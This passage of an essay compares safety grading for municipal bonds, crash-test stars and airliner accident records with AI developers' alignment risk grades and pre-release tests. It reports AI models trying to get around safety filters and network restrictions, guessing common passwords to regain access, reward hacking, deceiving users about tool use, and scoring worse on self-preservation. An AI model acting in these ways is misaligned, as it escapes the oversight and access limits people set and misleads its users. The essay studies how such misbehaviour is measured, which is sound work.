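Municipal bonds, which American cities and states sell, defaulted less often than corporate bonds with much higher grades. Over ten years, 0.42% of municipal bonds in the BBB category defaulted, half the rate for AAA corporate bonds. Bond Case Briefs noted that, judging by history, Chicago at Baa2 was a safer long-term investment than Microsoft at Aaa. Moody's had just downgraded Chicago over its debts and pension obligations.

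Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund (2017), in *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes*, tested whether this was an isolated oddity. An early version of their study, from 2011, covered the ratings that Moody's gave between 1980 and 2010. These are the shares of bonds first rated A that defaulted:

| Type of bond | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|
| Sovereign (national governments) | 0% |
| Municipal | 0.49% |
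| Corporate | 1.83% |
| Financial companies | 4.9% |
| Structured (claims on pools of loans) | 27.2% |

A-rated structured bonds defaulted at a rate of 27.2%, about 55 times the rate for A-rated municipal bonds. The period ends just after the 2008 crash, which hit structured bonds hardest, so that rate is a poor forecast for normal times. But the crash can't explain all of the difference between bond types, since corporate bonds also defaulted nearly four times as often as municipal ones.

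Moody's ratings reflect both the chance of default and how much investors would lose afterwards, so two bonds with the same letter can have different chances of defaulting. That might account for a factor of two or three. But to explain the gap between default rates of 0.49% for municipal bonds and 27.2% for structured ones, investors would have to lose 55 times as much on each municipal default as on each structured one.

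The 2017 paper uses several methods, including the accuracy ratio (also called the Gini ratio) and the speed at which ratings change after issue. Cornaggia and colleagues find substantial and persistent differences between classes of bond, and even between types of structured product. They conclude that the best explanations are the agencies' incentives, including who pays for the rating, and differences in the underlying risks. They also expect difficulty with rules that require ratings to perform comparably across classes. If they are right about the underlying risks, part of the problem would remain even if the agencies were perfectly honest.

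Moody's has given answers that are hard to reconcile. Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011) recounts that when the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, asked whether ratings were comparable across classes, a Moody's managing director replied that people use them to compare risk across "jurisdictions, industries and asset classes". The agency's current definitions add "(sf)" to every structured finance rating, which "should eliminate any presumption" that the rating will behave like others with the same letter. In the same passage, Moody's says it aims for broad equivalence over the long run. The marker is a fair warning, but investors can't tell from it whether an A (sf) is slightly riskier than a plain A or 15 times as risky.

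To bring municipal ratings into line with its others, Moody's began in spring 2010 to rate municipal bonds by expected loss, and it upgraded some of them as a result. The upgrades came from the new criteria rather than any change in the cities' finances. A study summarised by CFA Institute (2019) found that investors nevertheless accepted lower yields, relative to safer debt, in response to the upgrades. Investors evidently took the letter as a measure of absolute risk, regardless of how Moody's defined it.

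### "Very low" and "low" risk from AI models

Anthropic grades misalignment risk in words very similar to Moody's. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) rates the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from misaligned actions as "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". On Moody's scale, going from "very low" to "low" would be a downgrade from Aa to A.

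The grade moved from "very low" to "low" before Opus 5.5 came out, so the change isn't evidence that Opus 5.5 behaves worse than Opus 5. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the company's risk assessment, traces the change to that assessment, which Anthropic published on 14 August. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models at the time of publication, so Opus 5 was presumably graded "very low" in July and "low" three weeks later, without any change to the model.

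A lower grade for an unchanged model could mean that Anthropic had found new signs of danger, or only that it had become less sure of its earlier assessment, and someone who sees only the grade can't tell which.

Anthropic's earlier grades stayed at "very low" even though, by its own account, the risk had risen. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". By April 2026, the assessment of Mythos Preview was "very low", but higher than for earlier models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. The added comparisons serve the same purpose as the 1, 2 and 3 that Moody's puts after its letters, but their drawback is that each refers to a different set of older models.

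Anthropic describes its evidence for Opus 5's grade in some detail but doesn't give a probability, a time period, or an observation that would show the grade to be wrong. Its monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and an earlier version, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic doesn't consider occasional acts like these, done to complete a task, a sign of significant risk. That may well be correct, but without a threshold set in advance, outsiders can't tell what the model would have had to do to lose its "very low" grade. The summary of the Opus 5.5 system card also gives no number and refers readers to the August assessment.

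That assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), breaks the argument into claims with graded wording. One is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately hostile training, the training of the current models, and the alignment tests. Anthropic concludes from two of them that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. A model good at hiding its aims might defeat the tests and also make the experience with its predecessors look reassuring.

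Anthropic also relies heavily on comparison. It graded Opus 5 "very low" because Fable 5 had been "very low" and, in its judgment, Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no more worrying behaviour. Fable 5's grade was itself based on the April grade for Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions the same step for an earlier model, which inherited Mythos Preview's risk profile without a new risk report. Comparisons like these can rank models correctly, but if the April estimate was ten times too low, every grade based on it is too low as well, as in the example with the three bands.

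The bond market's comparability problem also occurs within a single company. Anthropic also uses "low" for the risk that its models help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, and for the risk from automated research. Readers can't tell from the word whether a "low" for weapons is as likely to end in disaster as a "low" for misalignment. ai.rud.is describes a retroactive downgrade of the weapons grade after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months.

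### What an ordinal alignment grade could still do

Moody's doesn't state probabilities because of the business cycle. That reason doesn't apply to AI developers, because their models' abilities and the access companies give those models have mostly gone up, so a grade held steady would become outdated. Their reason is a lack of data. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to count, so a figure such as 0.03% a year would be a falsely precise guess.

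Anthropic could still publish a probability range for a stated period, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per year. The width of the range would show how unsure the company is, and readers could decide whether they accept the upper end. They can't do that with a rating of "low", because what counts as low depends on what is at stake. An investor can accept a 0.05% yearly chance that a bond defaults, but many people would reject the same chance of a global catastrophe.

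Without such a range, an alignment grade can't show whether a model is safe enough to release or how Anthropic's "low" compares with another developer's. It can help a customer choose between two models that the same team graded by the same method at about the same time. A developer can also use it to decide which models to watch most closely, and to trigger a review before release when a model's grade is worse than its predecessor's.

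Developers could also test whether their grades are in the right order, as S&P does with the Gini ratio, by using small misdeeds instead of catastrophes. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). A rate just under that would produce nearly 100 cases per million completions, which is plenty for statistics. A developer could state the expected rate for each new model before release and publish the observed rate six months later. This would give the developer a calibrated scale for minor misbehaviour, though a model that broke rules only when it expected nobody to notice would still score well.

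## Turning test results into a score (crash-test stars)

A developer that published a model's expected rate of misbehaviour before release would be using tests to forecast how the model will behave in use. Car safety agencies have long made similar forecasts. For its star ratings, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses dummies to estimate a person's chance of serious injury in each test crash. It publishes the formulas, so anyone can trace how a car's crash results become the rating on its showroom sticker.

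### From dummy readings to a chance of injury

NHTSA (2008) set out the calculation that has applied since the 2011 models. In the frontal test, the car hits a rigid wall at 35 mph with a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman beside it. Sensors record what happens to the head, neck, chest and legs, and a formula turns each reading into a probability of injury. These are the formulas for the male dummy:

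- Head: Φ[(ln H − 7.45231) / 0.73998]. H is the head injury criterion, which reflects how hard and for how long the head slowed down, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
- Neck: 1 / (1 + e^(3.227 − 1.969N)). N combines the force along the neck with the force bending it.
- Chest: 1 / (1 + e^(10.546 − 1.568D^0.4612)). D is how far the chest was compressed, in millimetres, and the constant 10.546 is for a person aged 35, the average age of drivers.
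- Thigh and knee: 1 / (1 + e^(5.7949 − 0.5196F)). F is the force along the thigh, in kilonewtons.

The first three give the chance of a serious injury, and the last also counts moderate ones. Here are the results for the driver of an invented car:

| Part of the body | Reading | Chance of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Head | H = 300 | 0.91% |
| Neck | N = 0.30 | 6.68% |
| Chest | D = 25 mm | 2.59% |
| Thigh and knee | F = 2 kN | 0.85% |

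Converting the readings to injury risks matters because risk doesn't rise in proportion to the readings. If chest compression doubled from 25 mm to 50 mm, the chance of a serious chest injury would rise from 2.6% to about 27%. General Motors had proposed a weighted average of the raw readings. Ford objected that this assumed a straight-line relationship between readings and risk, and NHTSA agreed.

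NHTSA then combines the four chances as if the injuries were independent. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.9909 × 0.9332 × 0.9741 × 0.9915, or 0.893, so the driver's chance of at least one is 10.7%. Injuries in a real crash tend to occur together, which would make the true figure lower. But it can't be below 6.7%, the neck risk alone, or above 11.0%, the sum of all four, so the error from assuming independence is limited to about four percentage points here.

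The curves are a bigger source of doubt. Researchers derived the chest curve from crash tests on cadavers and compared it with injuries in real frontal crashes. The neck curve comes from paired tests on pigs and dummies, and it gives a 3.8% chance of serious injury when N is zero. Even if no sensor registered anything, a car would still have a combined risk of about 4.1%. An earlier chest curve for NHTSA's side-impact dummy had the same defect, and NHTSA replaced that curve but kept the neck curve.

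### From chances of injury to stars

Say the passenger's risk comes to 12.3%. The frontal result is the plain average of the two front seats, 11.5%.

In one of the two side tests, a barrier on wheels hits the car at 38.5 mph, and in the other, the car hits a pole at 20 mph. Suppose the driver's risk is 6% with the barrier and 20% with the pole. NHTSA weights these 80 to 20, in line with how many belted drivers each kind of crash kills, which gives a combined driver risk of 8.8%. It then averages that with a rear passenger's risk in the barrier test, here 5%, for a side result of 6.9%.

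General Motors wanted to weight each seat by how often someone sits in it. NHTSA refused, because carmakers would then have had little reason to protect the back seat. NHTSA was probably right, but a score designed to change behaviour can differ from one designed to predict harm, and this choice makes the score a less accurate estimate of the average occupant's risk.

The rollover result is the chance that the car will roll over in a single-vehicle crash. NHTSA estimates it without dummies, from police crash records, using the car's shape and a sharp steering test. It measures shape as half the distance between the left and right wheels divided by the height of the centre of gravity. A car with a ratio of 1.40 that keeps its wheels on the ground in the steering test has an 11.1% chance of rolling over in such a crash. NHTSA treats this chance as if it were a risk of injury, which it admits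 is only approximately true.

NHTSA divides each result by a baseline risk of 15% and combines the three with weights based on the injuries that belted occupants suffer in each type of crash:

| Test | Risk | Relative to 15% | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 11.5% | 0.77 | 5/12 | 0.32 |
| Side | 6.9% | 0.46 | 4/12 | 0.15 |
| Rollover | 11.1% | 0.74 | 3/12 | 0.19 |
| Overall | | | | 0.66 |

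An overall score below 0.67 earns five stars, below 1.00 four, below 1.33 three and below 2.67 two. The invented car gets five because the overall score is an average, although its frontal and rollover results would earn only four each. Averaging can hide even worse results. A car with a frontal risk of 15%, worth three stars, would still get five overall if its side risk were 4.5% and its rollover risk 8.9%. Some commenters on the plan warned NHTSA about this, and NHTSA also publishes the component ratings.

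Small changes can also lower a car's rating by a star. If the invented car has wheels 1.6 metres apart, raising its centre of gravity by two centimetres lowers the ratio to 1.35 and raises the overall score to 0.68, which is four stars. Rounding can matter too. In its 2008 notice, NHTSA said it would round an exact half to the nearest even digit, so 0.665 would become 0.66 and earn five stars. The agency was actually using ordinary rounding, which gives 0.67 and four stars. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2014) corrected the description after someone asked. Few people would have noticed the discrepancy if NHTSA had published only the stars, but every year it releases a calculator with its test readings.

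### Euro NCAP's minimums

Euro NCAP, the European testing organisation, comes much closer to the minimum rule. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) awards up to 100 points in each of four stages. Safe Driving covers technology such as driver monitoring and speed assistance. Crash Avoidance covers automatic braking and lane-keeping. Crash Protection is the traditional crash test plus protection for pedestrians and cyclists. Post-Crash Safety includes automatic emergency calls and how easily rescuers can get people out.

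The lowest-scoring stage determines a car's star rating. Once the scheme is fully in force, five stars will require 80 points in every stage, four will require 70, and so on down to 40 for one star. The previous scheme also set minimum scores in each area, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, but combined the category scores into the rating. Euro NCAP still calculates a weighted average, with half the weight on Crash Protection, but uses it only to choose the best cars of the year.

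To give carmakers time, Euro NCAP set lower thresholds for the first two stages in 2026 and 2027. Here is what they mean for another invented car, whose scores stay the same:

| Stage | Score | Needed for five stars in 2026 | In 2027 | From 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | 58 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash Avoidance | 78 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash Protection | 88 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Post-Crash Safety | 85 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
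| **Stars for this car** | | **5** | **4** | **3** |

The car is two points short of five stars in 2026, but Euro NCAP lets a stage borrow up to five spare points from a neighbouring one, and Crash Avoidance has eight to spare. Borrowing is meant mainly to keep the rating mathematically stable, so that a car doesn't lose a star over one or two points.

Under a separate rule within Crash Protection, a car can't have more than four stars if any part of an occupant's body gets a red rating in a physical test, however many points the car earns elsewhere. An AI grader could copy this rule, for example by denying the top grade to any model that sabotages its user's work, whatever its average score.

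### Why heavy and light cars can't be compared

The claim on NHTSA's website that ["More stars equal safer cars"] holds for the frontal test only when the cars being compared weigh about the same. The test crashes a car into a fixed wall, which reproduces a head-on crash between two cars of the same weight. When the weights differ, the crash is harder on the lighter car.

If a 2,400 kg car and a 1,200 kg car collide head-on at 35 mph each and lock together, the wreck moves at about 12 mph in the direction the heavier car was going. The heavier car's velocity changes by about 23 mph and the lighter car's by about 47 mph. In the wall test, each would have changed by about 35 mph. The lighter car's occupants could therefore be worse off than the heavier car's, even if the lighter car had more stars.

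NHTSA said in 2008 that the frontal and overall ratings can't be compared across weight classes, though the side and rollover ratings can. A carmaker could truthfully advertise that its heavy car had the best overall score of any model, but the score wouldn't show that the car was the safest on the road. Weight also protects a car's occupants partly by shifting danger to the people the car hits. NHTSA considered rating cars on the danger they pose to others but decided it had no data to support such a rating.

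In AI, the closest equivalent to a vehicle's weight class is how people use a model. Suppose a chatbot and a coding agent (a model that works through long tasks by itself) both misbehave in 0.01% of their outputs. A user who asks the chatbot one question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a bad answer. If the agent produces 1,000 outputs during a task and its lapses are independent, the task has about a 10% chance of including at least one lapse. The agent's lapses may also do more harm. Graders should therefore state which kind of use a grade covers, and the developer shouldn't quote it for other uses.

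### When nearly every car gets four or five stars

Recalculated with the current curves, the average driver's risk in NHTSA's frontal test fell from 30% for 1995 models to 15% for 2008 models. That may reflect safer cars, cars better suited to the test, or both. By 2008 most cars were earning four or five stars in the frontal test, which made the stars less useful. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* (2008) acknowledged that the agency had not substantially revised its criteria since introducing them, which for frontal crashes was with the 1979 models.

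The new scale was meant to spread cars across the star ratings again. NHTSA set the boundary between three and four stars at the average 2008 risk and reserved five stars for roughly the best 15% of cars. A five-star 2010 car and a four-star 2011 car can't be compared by their stars, because the ratings are based on different tests and limits.

NHTSA then kept the 15% baseline fixed so that buyers could compare cars from different years, but as a result most cars again scored near the top of the scale. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* complains that the stars have become a "participation trophy", with nearly all manufacturers earning four or five. A pass mark has the same problem. NHTSA gives a checkmark to cars whose forward collision warning meets its standard, and its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) reports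 that the share of cars that pass rose from about 6% in 2011 to 92% in 2023. The agency credits the checkmark with encouraging improvement. It may have helped, although the technology might have spread anyway. But a mark that 92% of cars have no longer helps a buyer choose.

The same notice delayed the next update from 2026 to 2027 models, after carmakers objected that they had too little time and that NHTSA had not published the pedestrian test procedures. That update, decided in late 2024, adds pedestrian protection and four more driver-assistance technologies, with checkmarks instead of stars. In August 2026 NHTSA proposed further delays. PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary of that proposal, gives a delay of one year for a crash-avoidance rating and two years for updated overall ratings. NHTSA would also drop the steering test for rollover, starting with 2027 models. Comments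 are due by 16 October 2026, and the 2008 formulas still determine the stars.

Euro NCAP usually raises its standard every few years, and The Car Expert says a rating normally remains valid for six or seven years. This keeps the stars useful for choosing between new cars but makes them a poor measure of whether cars are getting safer over time.

A grader can raise its standards and still track progress over time if it bases its grades on a measurement that stays fixed. NHTSA's percentages show that frontal risk halved between 1995 and 2008, which the stars alone could not show. New tests are easier to apply to old AI models than to old cars, because a crash tester has to find an old car and destroy it, while a developer that keeps its old models can run the new test on all of them. The developer could then raise the standard for a top alignment grade and regrade earlier models on the same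 day.

### Checking the stars against real injuries

A risk of 10.7% in a test crash is a prediction about people, so researchers can check it against records of real crashes. Comparing deaths per car at each star rating would be misleading, because highly rated cars are often newer, and newer cars have better equipment for avoiding crashes. NHTSA estimated in 2008 that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, prevents 59% of the relevant crashes. If those crashes caused a third of all deaths, cars with the system would have about 20% fewer deaths regardless of their star rating. Heavier cars also do better in collisions, and cautious people may choose highly rated cars.

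A fairer method is to look only at head-on collisions between two rated cars and see which driver died. Both drivers were in the same crash, so differences in how often their cars crash don't affect the comparison. The analyst still has to adjust for the cars' weights, seat belt use and the drivers' ages, and a good result would support only the frontal-crash stars.

NHTSA has checked some of its measures against real crashes and injuries and acted on the results. It fitted the rollover formula to real crashes and later compared it with about 7,000 single-vehicle crashes of cars with stability control, where it appeared to hold. It considered rating child seats but declined, partly because limited tests with a dummy of a six-year-old did not correlate with real injuries. The August 2026 proposal would drop a set of side airbag tests because, according to PRIA, they have shown no correlation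 with real injuries and are hard to reproduce. Checking measures against real outcomes is a good standard for any grader, though NHTSA would have done better to check the airbag tests before asking carmakers to report on up to 30 test positions per car.

### Comparing AI tests with conduct in use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check by OpenAI on its own models. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted how often those replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about the use of tools. After release, the same grader counted how often each kind appeared in real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations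 from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The researchers compared this method with a more common test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulation predicted it correctly 92% of the time for these behaviours, and 84% of the time across all 20 behaviours. Difficult prompts can still show what a model does under pressure, but a better score on them would have given a developer little basis for telling users that the model would misbehave less often.

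Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91, but the previous model's rates would probably correlate well with the actual rates too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others.

The simulation was no better overall than simply assuming that the new model would behave like the previous one. The researchers made their main predictions for GPT-5.4 and fixed them before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The simulation was more accurate than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8 of 11. The test was therefore most useful for behaviours that had changed between models, but nobody can be sure before release which those will be. Any alignment test should face the same comparison, since a test that predicts no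 better than the previous model's rates adds nothing to a forecast.

The worst error was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model) that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, such as tools that behave differently. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real setting would have reduced the largest error for GPT-5.4 to a factor of about 2.5.

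Another advantage of the simulation is that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they do in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. An independent team could also use the method to check a developer's numbers without access to its users' conversations, because forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats, were weaker but still informative.

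The study has some important gaps. The same automated grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so any misbehaviour it can't recognise is missing from both. The ChatGPT data excluded business customers, conversations with attachments and OpenAI's coding product, where a misaligned model might do more damage. The study also measured misbehaviour in replies rather than harm to people. In crash-test terms, OpenAI has shown that dummy readings in the laboratory roughly match dummy readings on the road, but it hasn't yet compared them with injuries.

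*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of 37 behaviours, leaves even the first of these comparisons, checking scores against incident reports and user complaints, to future work. An overall score needs that check because models that scored well in general tended to score worse on self-preservation, the only behaviour with this pattern. If self-preservation turned out to cause the most serious incidents, the overall ranking could point buyers towards the wrong models.

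## Estimating rare failures from a track record (aviation)

OpenAI could tell that its forecast for calculator hacking was wrong because the behaviour happened often enough to measure. Airliner crashes are far rarer, so anyone who grades airliner safety has to decide how much they can infer from a few crashes, or from none.

### Choosing what to count

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died. Whether flying became safer that year depends on the measure. The accident rate fell from 1.42 per million flights in 2024, but IATA's fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, nearly tripled from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights. The two measures also rank regions differently. Asia-Pacific airlines had a lower accident rate than European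 airlines (0.91 against 1.30) but a higher fatality risk (0.15 against zero).

Even death counts differ between sources. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 67 deaths on board for the same year. Boeing leaves out turboprops. It also left out the crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board, because investigators had not yet determined the cause.

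Boeing's table of hull losses (aircraft destroyed or never repaired) shows a higher rate for the Airbus A350, at 0.46 per million flights, than for the Boeing 737 MAX, at 0.27. The A350's only loss was a runway collision in Tokyo in 2024, in which all 379 people on board survived and five people in the other aircraft died. The 737 MAX's two losses killed all 346 people on board. A rate that weighted each loss by the share of its passengers killed would be zero for the A350 and still 0.27 for the MAX.

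Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, has worked for decades on how to measure airline safety. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), he and Alexander Wang recommend measuring safety by the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. They count a crash that kills every passenger as 1 and a crash that kills a fifth of them as 0.2, then divide the total by the number of flights. They object to counting deaths because a plane that hits a mountain with 150 passengers aboard is no stronger evidence of poor safety than one that hits it with 50. By 2024, however, Barnett considered deaths per boarding the most defensible measure, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. There was one death per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968–1977.

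The choice of denominator matters as much. Suppose a short-haul airline has one fatal accident in 2 million one-hour flights, and a long-haul airline has one in 1 million eight-hour flights. The short-haul airline is twice as safe per flight, but the long-haul airline is four times as safe per hour. Boeing divides by departures because accidents correlate more closely with departures than with hours flown. Cruising takes up 57% of a typical flight but accounts for 10% of fatal accidents, while landing takes up 1% and accounts for 35%.

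### An airline report card

In 1997 the Air Travelers Association, a US group, gave airlines letter grades based on their fatal accident rates. An airline with no more than one fatal accident per million flights got an A, and one with more than one per 250,000 got an F. Barnett and Wang point out that a small airline with 200,000 flights scores 100 and gets an A if it has no fatal accidents, but scores 50 and gets an F if a single accident kills one passenger.

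If 100 such airlines all had a true rate of one fatal accident per million flights, on average 82 would have no fatal accidents and get an A, and 18 would get an F. None could get a B, C or D. An airline five times as dangerous would still have a 37% chance of an A.

Large airlines are hard to rank too. Between 1987 and 1996, passengers on USAir's domestic flights had a 1 in 2.5 million chance of dying per flight, about five times the risk on the other big US airlines. But Barnett and Wang calculate that if all these airlines had been equally safe, the unluckiest would still have had a record that bad 11% of the time. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others', so a passenger who chose an airline by its record in 1986 would have chosen USAir.

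### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to find how much a clean record proves. If something has a probability *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000 trials without a failure.

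The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal accidents from the start of passenger service in 1976 until a crash near Paris on 25 July 2000. Phillips (2000) observed in the Washington Post that it had gone from the safest plane on earth to the most dangerous, "statistically speaking". AirDisaster's *Accident Rates By Aircraft* gives Concorde 12.5 fatal events per million flights, based on one event in 80,000 flights.

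Neither ranking accounted for the uncertainty in Concorde's crash rate. Before the crash, the rule of three gave an upper limit of 3/80,000, or 37.5 per million flights, so the true rate could have been higher than the 12.5 per million calculated after the crash. Even then, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.3 to 70 per million. AirSafe Journal rightly asked whether 12.5 was a fair measure of the risk.

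The fatal Concorde fire in 2000 began with a burst tyre and a ruptured fuel tank. French investigators counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated Concorde tyres, and in six of them debris had pierced a fuel tank. An engineer would have learned more about the danger by studying those six cases than by counting crashes.

The Boeing 787 had a much longer clean record. Boeing (2025) announced on 30 April that the 787 had made nearly 5 million flights without a fatal accident, which puts the upper limit on its fatal accident rate at 0.6 per million flights. Six weeks later, Air India 171, a 787, crashed after take-off. One crash in about 5 million flights is a rate of 0.2 per million, well below the earlier limit and close to the 0.16 hull losses per million of the 737NG, a common and well-regarded jet. The crash therefore gave little reason to think the 787 was less safe than other modern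 airliners.

Boeing's 2026 table still shows the 787 at a rate of 0.00, because Boeing excludes crashes whose cause is undetermined. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) leaves out the 787 crash for a similar reason, so Boeing's self-interest alone doesn't explain the exclusion. A crash can stay excluded for years. Boeing added a 2016 EgyptAir crash only in its latest edition, after officials reclassified it as a fire. The rule helps analysts who study causes, but it makes the rate misleading for passengers, whose risk includes unexplained crashes.

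### The 737 MAX and its predecessors

A new aircraft model has no safety record, so people judge it by the records of related models. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as the latest version of a design from the 1960s, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved it by amending the original certificate. Its predecessor, the 737NG, has had 0.08 fatal hull losses per million flights, a rate that would have given the MAX a top grade.

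A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. In both cases, false readings from one sensor caused new software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The MAX had made about 650,000 flights by the second crash, so its fatal crash rate was about 3 per million flights, nearly 40 times its predecessor's. At the predecessor's rate, the chance of at least one fatal crash in that many flights would have been 5%, and the chance of two or more about 1 in 800. Bad luck was still a plausible explanation after the first crash, but not after the second.

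The FAA had more than a count of crashes to go on. In December 2018 its engineers estimated that, without a fix, the defect would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the malfunction, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, when a House committee released it.

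The estimate of fifteen crashes in roughly 200 million flights works out to less than 0.1 per million from a single defect, which nearly equals the 737NG's rate from all causes. The estimate was probably far too low. It assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. At the estimated rate, the chance of another such crash in the 19 weeks before the Ethiopian Airlines accident was only about 1%.

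The MAX's current rate of 0.27 hull losses per million flights is based on two losses in about 7.4 million flights. It combines the original aircraft with the redesigned one, which returned to service in late 2020. The original's rate was about 3 per million. The redesigned version has had no hull losses in more than 6 million flights, which puts the upper limit on its rate at a little under 0.5 per million. The combined rate isn't a good estimate for either version.

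### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators have to judge a design before it has a record. FAA guidance sets a target of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour for any failure that would probably destroy an airliner. Engineers derived this number from the record of older jets, which had roughly one serious accident per million hours. Failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one per 10 million hours. If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, each can have a hundredth of that rate, which is one per billion hours.

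The target applies only to failures that the manufacturer classes as catastrophic. Boeing put an MCAS malfunction in a lower class, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it, so MCAS never had to meet the target. As with dams, an error in the hazard class undermined the safety requirements based on it.

Engineers can test hardware parts separately and calculate how often enough of them would fail together. Software fails because of design errors rather than wear. These errors are in every copy from the first day, and there is no list of parts with known failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argue that testing can't show that software meets the target either. By the rule of three, demonstrating the target would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A laboratory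 running 10,000 copies day and night would need 34 years to reach that total. According to Boeing, all the world's jet airliners have flown just under 2 billion hours since 1959.

Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. The first is to fix errors as they are found and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They object that each fix creates a slightly different program, and that the extrapolation would have to go far beyond any rate observed in the tests. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But nobody can confirm that independence without testing for joint failures, which takes as long as testing directly for the target failure rate. The assumption may also be false.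 In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 separately written versions of one program, and versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by considering how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. They calculated that if an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for *t* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is only about 50%. The assessor would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds on the next billion. An assessor who claims more after a short test must have started out confident, and the claim then rests mostly on whatever justified that confidence.

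The aviation industry argues that other evidence can justify confidence that failures will be rare. For the most critical software, its standard, DO-178, requires developers to trace every piece of code to a written requirement, test every condition that can affect a decision, and have people other than the programmers check much of the work. It doesn't require a failure rate. Manufacturers also add redundancy, such as different computers running different software, and give pilots a simpler backup.

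This is a good reason to expect a low failure rate, but it doesn't establish what that rate is. The older Airbus A320 family, whose pilots fly through computers, has made around 190 million flights. If those flights averaged two hours and no flight-control software error ever caused a crash, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 8 in a billion per hour, still eight times the target. Yet 380 million hours is much stronger evidence than any laboratory could provide, both for the process and for the aircraft. It is reasonable to conclude that critical aviation software is very reliable, but nobody knows whether it meets the target.

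### How many tests an AI model would need

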